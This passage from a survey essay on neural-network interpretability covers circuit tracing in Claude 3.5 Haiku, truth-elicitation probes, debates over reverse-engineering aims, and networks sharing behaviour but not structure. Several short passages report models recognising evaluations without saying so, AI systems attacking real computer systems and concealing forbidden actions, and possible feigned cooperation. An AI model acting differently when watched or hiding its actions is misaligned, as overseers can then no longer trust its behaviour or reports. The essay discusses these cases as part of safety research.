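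Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the consistency rule in the TruthfulQA test uses the correct labels to decide which answers must be labelled alike, so one obviously false answer can reveal the status of several others. This flaw probably makes the 90.9% too high. When they ran the original ICM code on the helpfulness task, accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Their probe based on mutual predictability performed about as well as CCS. They found this unsurprising because both methods favour directions that separate the examples by a wide margin.

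*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the successes. It treats coherence as a way of favouring answers to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability, and proves that this works when the model's probabilities closely approximate the process that generated the data. On this account, most of the wrong answers are excluded by everything the model has learned from its training text, not by a general law about truth.

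A weak consistency condition becomes a problem when something other than truth is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, repeated self-labelling and several other methods in such cases. Adding a sentence in which a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points.

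Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The exceptions combined many directions, but were unreliable on the other tests. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

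Canavan and colleagues did not test richer consistency conditions, so one might still work. But such a condition would have to separate a model's knowledge from a character's opinion by some difference other than logical consistency, and nobody has yet identified a reliable one.

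## Tracing circuits in a large language model: the bottom-up programme at scale

The methods for finding truth start from a concept that researchers chose in advance. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published an attempt to start instead from the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the character-counting study. For one prompt at a time, researchers traced which features contributed to the answer and how they affected one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings. The result is the same kind of explanation as the circuit for modular addition, but for a commercial model that has to deal with almost any text.

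### A stand-in with readable parts

Tracing an answer through a transformer's layers of neurons is difficult because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers of neurons. Its units are the features. If x_ℓ is the list of activations that enters layer ℓ, the features in that layer have the activations

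a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where E_ℓ is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU replaces every value below a threshold with zero. The imitation of the neurons' output in layer ℓ is then

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where the matrices D translate features back into ordinary activations. Training reduces the gap between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, and it also penalises features for being active. Because of this penalty, only about 235 of the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku are active at a typical word or word piece. A person can usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

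The sum runs over all earlier layers, so one feature can affect many later layers directly, which shortens the chains of features. In one comparison on a smaller model, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But the shorter chains can hide what the model does. With separate transcoders, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthened each other. The cross-layer version merged these steps.

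### From features to a graph

For each prompt, the researchers copied the original model's attention patterns into the stand-in and added a correction, called an error node, wherever the features failed to reproduce the neurons' output. With these corrections, the stand-in produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

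Once the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effects of features on one another are linear. A feature s with activation a_s contributes

A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t

to a later feature t, and the input to t is the sum of all such contributions. Suppose that a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a feature that promotes names of capitals, and 0.3 from an error node. Its input is 3.5. (These numbers are invented, and real features have many more inputs.) The contributions form an attribution graph, with features as its nodes and their effects on one another as its edges.

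Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. The researchers express each contribution as a share of everything that enters a node, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the example, the Texas feature supplies 57% of the input. If a Dallas feature supplies 80% of the Texas feature's input, the route from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 0.8 × 0.57, or about 0.46. With all the shares in one matrix A, the total influence of each node on every other is

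B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A² covers the two-step routes, A³ the three-step routes and so on, and I is the identity matrix. Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically shrinks the graph to a tenth of its nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour it accounts for. Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand, because they found no automatic method that did this well enough.

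All of this describes the stand-in. To test whether it applies to the original model, the researchers intervene there, usually by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They choose the labels and groups before seeing the results. But they make the test less strict by holding the attention patterns fixed and, typically, by trying several layers and reporting the one with the largest effect. Up to the layer where they intervene, the direct effects also match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output.

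### From Dallas to Austin

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or identified the state first and then its capital.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features then both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which is a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

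Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features that promote capitals instead made the model output something other than a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone, which might change an answer just by damaging the model, because damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

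The experiment establishes the two-step route for this prompt, but it does not show that the model always reasons this way about facts. Earlier studies of other models found such routes for some questions and not for others.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths, rather than adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1 as people do on paper. In one path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5, which gives the last digit. Another path estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

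When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, which is a separate skill from adding, so its explanation did not reliably show how it had calculated the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features for specific pairs of digits "lookup table" features, and they give an argument for why something like them has to exist. A feature adds up contributions from its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected sums of 5 directly from the two numbers. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Write g for the contribution of the first number and h for that of the second. Then

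[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. So no feature can detect a sum in one step, and the network needs an intermediate stage. A feature can, however, detect one particular pair of last digits in one step.

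This is a small piece of reasoning from a constraint in the middle of a constructive explanation. It applies to anything that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and it uses no facts about Claude 3.5 Haiku or its training. But it doesn't show what the intermediate stage looks like, and the researchers had to trace the circuit to find out.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size nearly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report the mismatch and advise against reading too much into such numbers. A constructive theory can usually accommodate a mismatch like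 this, since many other features were active and any of them could have shifted the answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a list of academic references, in which the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it much less likely that the circuit is an accident of one prompt.

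Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, divided up the same computation differently. They started from how language models represent numbers and found waves with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, combined much as in the Clock. Some of the transcoder's features look like thresholded sums of such waves, but others, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't. Ameisen and colleagues say their features aren't guaranteed to be the simplest way to split up the computation.

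### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the features are an imperfect copy. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for a smaller model with 18 layers. When the researchers ran the smaller model's stand-in without corrections, its most likely next word matched the model's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the model got wrong and those where it was at least 80% confident. The error nodes fill such gaps in a graph but have no interpretation. In a graph for a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the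 disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to the option labelled B but did not show how the model identified it as correct.

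Inactive features are missing too, although some behaviour depends on them. The model has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made something up requires knowing what switched those features off.

Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders made this worse, so reducing the reconstruction error tends to produce parts that apply to fewer situations. In the kinetic theory, by contrast, the same molecules appear in every calculation.

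Each graph also applies only to its own prompt. The transcoder has fixed connections between features, which could in principle give a general wiring diagram, but many of the strongest ones link features that are never active together and so have no effect. For addition, the researchers got around this by considering only features that were active on sums of numbers up to 99, but they had less success elsewhere.

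When the researchers made the same change in the stand-in and the real model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over more layers. They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. So the graphs are useful for choosing which experiments to run, but a long chain of features needs separate checks along the way.

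### Later tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public library for making attribution graphs of models with openly available weights. A follow-up that year in Anthropic's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, partly closed the gap around attention. It explains attention patterns by pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position attended to. The researchers could then confirm some hypotheses from the first round that they had been unable to test, and they also found unexpected mechanisms. Many questions about attention remain open.

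Newer tools concentrate on what an activation represents rather than the whole computation that leads to an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

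The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked the audit findings by other methods. A description also doesn't show which earlier features produced the activation or what the model does with it.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool for finding the concepts represented in a middle layer, using averages of how small changes there affect later computation. In an informal update in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Texas in the Dallas prompt would be an example of such a step.

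### What the programme has to assume

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for this kind of reverse engineering, by four conditions on its explanations:

- They are model-level, which means they concern the network itself and not the larger software system around it.
- They are ontic, meaning that they refer to things that really exist and not just to convenient fictions.
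- They are causal-mechanistic, so they follow a chain of causes step by step from input to output.
- They are falsifiable.

Attribution graphs meet the first condition easily. Whether they meet the second is less clear, because their features belong to a stand-in model, and a graph explains the original model only if those features correspond to something inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for this is stricter than matching outputs, since they call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. By that standard, the error nodes and the differences that grow over many layers matter more than the exact match at the output.

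The third condition is closest to Einstein's distinction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with "nomological" ones, which appeal to general laws, and "telic" ones, which appeal to a purpose. The latter two correspond roughly to principle and optimality explanations, so their definition would exclude both the derivation of the circle of months from word counts and the theorem about the best weights for modular addition.

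Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the programme depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A model may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with a good explanation, but others might be impossible for anyone to understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call those alien concepts. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class of "explanatory complexity", and the weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

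Despite its name, this is not a principle in Einstein's sense, because nobody has established it by observing many networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave arguments for its truth to later work. They also have not yet defined the class of explanatory complexity, so for now a defender could say that any incomprehensible model falls outside it.

The results from Claude 3.5 Haiku don't settle whether the model uses concepts that people lack. It may have used such concepts on the prompts that yielded no satisfying account, but most of the known failures have more ordinary causes, such as a transcoder that is too small or attention patterns that the method ignores. The successes mostly involve familiar concepts, such as Texas and last digits.

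Lindsey and colleagues present their method as a microscope that requires few assumptions. Researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts the transcoder should find, such as Texas. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that related methods assume concepts are sparse and correspond to directions in the activations, and the transcoder builds in similar assumptions. If a concept doesn't have that form, the method will probably split it into pieces or leave it in the error nodes.

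### The dispute over aims

The case for full reverse engineering is partly about safety. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, also mentions scientific and legal uses. Models predict patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists find hard to interpret, and the law requires some decisions to be explainable. Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, describes the approach in detail. Ameisen and colleagues summarise their own version in four steps: divide the network into components, describe them, work out how they interact, and check the result.

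Lindsey and colleagues also argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, though a simple probe may be enough to test it. They had expected the model to improvise the end of each line when writing rhyming verse, but found that after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the next line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined, and a researcher who tested only for improvisation would have missed them.

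Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of this work have produced little insight because it rests on a mistaken assumption. They doubt that anyone can reduce a system as complex as a large language model to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. People who study other complex systems, such as the weather, usually begin with large-scale patterns instead of the smallest parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott want interpretability researchers to do the same and favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop.

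Anthropic's own results give this argument some support. Lindsey and colleagues call the model's complexity their most consistent finding and say that a faithful description seems to need an overwhelmingly large graph. But the California swap shows that a partial description can predict the result of a new experiment, so "little insight" is too harsh. Researchers working from the top also have difficulty knowing what they have found, as the probes that tracked Alice's opinion instead of the truth showed.

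The interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed direction for more practical reasons. In March 2025, it gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders and had been its main tool, after finding that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a wider move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier reverse-engineered the network for modular addition, and he and two of his co-authors had worked on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

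The team now starts from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, chooses those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measures progress on tasks with testable results. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers used directions in its activations to suppress this awareness and checked whether the model then behaved worse, which required neither a circuit nor a general theory.

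Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a mechanism helps most when several explanations fit the same behaviour, for example when a model might be pretending to cooperate. He also expected such understanding to carry over better to future models, which may differ greatly from today's. As evidence of progress, he pointed to networks trained with most of their weights at zero, which have much smaller circuits.

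The first of these arguments seems strong. A test task shows only whether a method works on that task, and a probe can pass it by using a feature that correlates with the right one. The second is harder to judge. Even within Claude 3.5 Haiku, features carry over unevenly. The feature for 6 and 9 also helps with dates in academic references, but each feature for "during" was active on only some of the twelve prompts.

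By December 2026, Anthropic had moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team once aimed mainly to understand networks fully through their components, but now puts more weight on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it did so. Lindsey also writes that training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team still does basic research, but at several levels of description, not only that of features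 and circuits.

### Which positions the distinction separates

Einstein's distinction doesn't separate these programmes. Full reverse engineering is constructive, because it builds behaviour up from features and their connections. Representation engineering works top-down, but it isn't a principle theory. Pragmatic researchers use whichever method works. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, further blur the contrast between top-down and bottom-up work. They want researchers to borrow strategies from the life sciences and look for the functional organisation of the whole system, and they call this mechanistic too.

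Ambitious and pragmatic researchers disagree mostly about purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that how precise an explanation should be depends on its intended use. Guaranteeing that a model is safe requires far more detail than detecting when it represents that it is being tested. The pragmatic programme can also rely on a much weaker assumption than Explanatory Optimism, since it needs only the relevant concepts to be understandable. The two sides also disagree about a factual question, how soon reverse engineering will produce useful results, but both could accept the same account of the Dallas prompt.

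Hendrycks and Hiscott's deeper disagreement with the reverse engineers is about whether people could understand a full account even if they had one. Their reasoning resembles Einstein's when he despaired of constructive efforts and looked for a general principle. But he had thermodynamics as an example to follow, and representation engineering has no comparable laws yet. It would come closer to having them if researchers could say in advance which concepts must have a direction in a new model, and why.

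Einstein's distinction separates all these programmes from work such as the derivation of the circle of months, but a single paper can contain both kinds of work. The argument that no feature can detect a sum in one step would probably not count as mechanistic interpretability under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because it doesn't follow a chain of causes. Yet it explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku needs something like its lookup features, while the graph for 36 + 59 shows only that the model has them.

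## Same output, different internals: networks that share a function but not a structure

All the circuits researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku belong to one trained network. Another network might get the same answers by a different method, just as the Clock and the Pizza are different methods of doing modular addition. The more often this happens, the harder it is to deduce a network's internal structure from its behavior.

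### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes in the position of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Plotting any internal neuron's activation at every pixel produces a picture of that neuron too.

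One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each generated by its own network, and picked the ones they liked. The site then combined and randomly altered the networks for those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections, to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, so nobody needed to have a final picture in mind, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

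Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, to match the first network's skull image. After 100,000 steps, the two images looked identical. Because the networks share an architecture, they also share the symmetries it fixes, so those symmetries can't explain any difference between their internals.

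In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's neurons show patchworks of fine, irregular patterns, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In a Picbreeder apple, a single weight swings the stem. Changing a weight in the trained networks mostly distorts the picture in ways that make no sense for a skull or an apple.

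Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internals a "fractured entangled representation". Fractured means a network handles one regularity, such as the similarity between the two sides, in several separate places. Entangled means features that should vary separately, such as an apple's size and its stem, change together. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation".

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a simpler example, the function |x|. One can build it from two ReLU neurons and a weight k = 1:

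k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)).

Changing k to 1.1 makes both arms of the V steeper. Now suppose each arm has its own weight instead, with a = b = 1:

a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x).

Both networks compute the same symmetric function. Changing a to 1.1 raises the output at x = 2 from 2 to 2.2 but leaves it at 2 for x = −2, so the function is no longer symmetric. Changing k in the other network keeps its function symmetric.

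The two skull networks pose the same problem for anyone who reasons from symmetry. Someone who inferred from the nearly symmetric picture that the neurons were symmetric too would have been right about the Picbreeder network but wrong about its copy.

### Objections to the skull experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is well organised along directions that combine many neurons. Redrawing each layer along its main directions of variation made the pictures only slightly more orderly. They also shifted groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on which directions one treats as basic. The Picbreeder skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull still broke up. Networks that used only ReLU neurons had the same kind of disorder.

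A more serious weakness is that Kumar and colleagues judged all this by eye. They also chose which weight changes to show in the paper, although they tried to make the examples representative and published the full set online. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) altered each non-zero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. Their score is the fraction of weights that passed. It is more objective than judging by eye, but a weight that barely affects the picture also passes, so the score partly measures robustness.

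Do and colleagues' results suggest that gradient descent need not produce disorder. They kept the Picbreeder network's unusual wiring, reset the remaining weights at random and retrained it, and the internal pictures were partly organised and often symmetric. Kumar and colleagues had tried something similar with the original, unlayered network, but training got stuck in all three runs before it reproduced the skull. Do and colleagues also repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the rest more orderly. Networks cut to the same number of weights by standard pruning methods scored zero. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers, which varied by picture. Even so, training never reached the Picbreeder solutions.

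In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the loss instead. They added a second network to compress the main network's activations, and penalised the main network when the compression failed. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric neurons, although the results varied with the starting weights and the butterfly's body was slightly wrong. A similar penalty on the attention weights of a transformer learning division modulo 97 cut the typical time to grokking from 98,000 steps to 8,000. The disorder therefore seems to depend on how people use gradient descent, which is roughly what Kumar and colleagues meant by blaming only "conventional" training.

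It is much less clear what we can learn about large language models from tiny picture networks. Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as a metaphor for everything a large model can do, and look for signs of fracture in its answers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. A 2025 image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

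A fractured network might well make such mistakes, but so might a network that has seen few pictures of ape hands. GPT-4 added the animals correctly, but Kumar and colleagues reply that this doesn't prove its internals are unified, since the trained network's skull was perfect too. That is fair, but it means correct answers can never be strong evidence against their hypothesis, so testing it requires examining the network's internals.

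The internal evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 as an example of a model using a collection of rules of thumb. Yet the model's feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when it predicted the year of a journal volume, which is the kind of reuse they say fractured networks lack. The skull network also learned from only one picture. They suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric, but they didn't test this.

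Lehman and Stanley argue that the internals matter even when the output is perfect, because the networks behave differently when they have to learn something new. They took networks that compute |x|, repeatedly trained them towards another slope and back using only positive values of x, and then tested them on negative values. Networks with a unified structure, which they had built by hand, forgot much less there than networks trained from scratch. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over their copies. The advantage depends on the new task fitting the network's structure, and even a suitable change can break that structure if it is too large.

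### Many explanations of one network

The two skulls come from different networks, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that researchers can disagree about a single network even when they know every weight.

Researchers trained very small networks on logic tasks such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. More than one algorithm can compute XOR. One checks "A or B" and "A and B", then answers yes if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks "A without B" and "B without A", then answers yes if either is true.

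Even with one algorithm, it can be unclear which neuron does what. Take a network with two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(2A + 2B − 1),

and the output 3h₁ − 2h₂, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

| A and B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both true | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If we count h₁ as "on" above ½ and h₂ as "on" above 2, then h₁ computes "A or B" and h₂ computes "A and B". If we instead count h₁ as on above 1½ and h₂ as on above ½, then h₁ computes "A and B" and h₂ computes "A or B". Both descriptions fit all of the network's activations, and both lead to the right output.

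An intervention can tell them apart. If we run the network with both inputs false but paste in the value h₁ = 1 from a run with one true input, the output becomes 3, which is above ½ and so counts as true. We should expect this if h₁ computes "A or B". If h₁ computed "A and B", pasting in this value should have changed nothing. The other possible swaps also fit the "A or B" description.

Méloux and colleagues studied XOR networks that had two hidden layers and were small enough to examine exhaustively. They tested two common ways of looking for an explanation, and neither gave a unique answer.

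Researchers can first look for a circuit that still gives the right answers after they delete the rest of the network. In one network with three neurons per hidden layer, Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that did this perfectly. They then listed every way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, which gave 45,543 labellings, or about 536 per circuit on average.

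The alternative is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that carry out its steps. Each match is tested with an intervention like the one above, where swapping a value in the network must have the same effect as swapping it in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the same network and found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Interventions are a stricter test, but they don't guarantee a single answer. For example, if a network computes "A or B" in one layer and copies the result to the next, swapping either copy would have the same effect.

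These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. In another XOR network, one circuit had 24 labellings. Half assigned "not both" to one first-layer neuron and "neither" to its neighbour, while the other half did the reverse, as in the example above. Some of the 24 were close variants, and two differed only by an extra gate that never changes the result. XOR also has only four inputs, which leaves few chances to catch a wrong explanation.

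But the problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced these numbers but still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

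Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may be happy with any explanation that works, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions. Those who want to know which mechanism the network uses need stricter tests. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, so Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test, which is how the molecular hypothesis became credible.

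### The same problem in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but several papers from 2026 indicate that Méloux and colleagues' finding extends beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has an enormous number of possible circuits, so some very different ones will add up to nearly the same final scores. If the top-scoring answer leads by enough, the small differences in scores don't change it.

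*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers varied the inputs, their search method returned circuits with different parts that could replace one another. As the title suggests, the model may have one mechanism with several interchangeable parts rather than many mechanisms. In that case, a less detailed description could still be unique.

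But it is difficult to find the right level of detail for describing a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five models and found that circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of neurons, were consistent from one example to the next but also much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but differed between examples of it.

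Alternative circuits seem to be less common when a model is confident in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found this by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Uniqueness is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it for a particular answer.

Training the same model again can change its circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied a task in which a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for this. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two, and in each of them exactly one pair was enough. With a different threshold for what counts as enough, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three. All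 six models were at least 98.9% accurate. In one language model, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training.

### Do networks converge?

There is also evidence that networks become more alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from text and another from images.

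Researchers test this by giving pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then checking whether items that are similar for one model are also similar for the other. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the similarities at once. Others compare only each item's nearest neighbours, counting how many of its ten closest items in one model are also among its ten closest in the other.

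*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a model's size can inflate these scores in two ways. The first is through width, because CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. The neighbour measure hardly has this problem. With 1,024 items, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are.

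Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer models allow 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to have a high best match by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if their representations didn't converge.

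To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score many times. If chance alone exceeds a score of τ only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with τ = 0.5 becomes 0.2. When the reported score was the best from many layers, the whole search was repeated after each shuffle.

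Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For the neighbour measure, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. But when they compared the distances between nearby items, the agreement disappeared.

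Two models can give items the same nearest neighbours but place them at different distances. If three items lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line in one model and at 0, 1 and 30 in another, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both. Gröger and colleagues make the weaker claim that networks converge on which items are neighbours, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found the same pattern with videos and text, although only for the larger video models.

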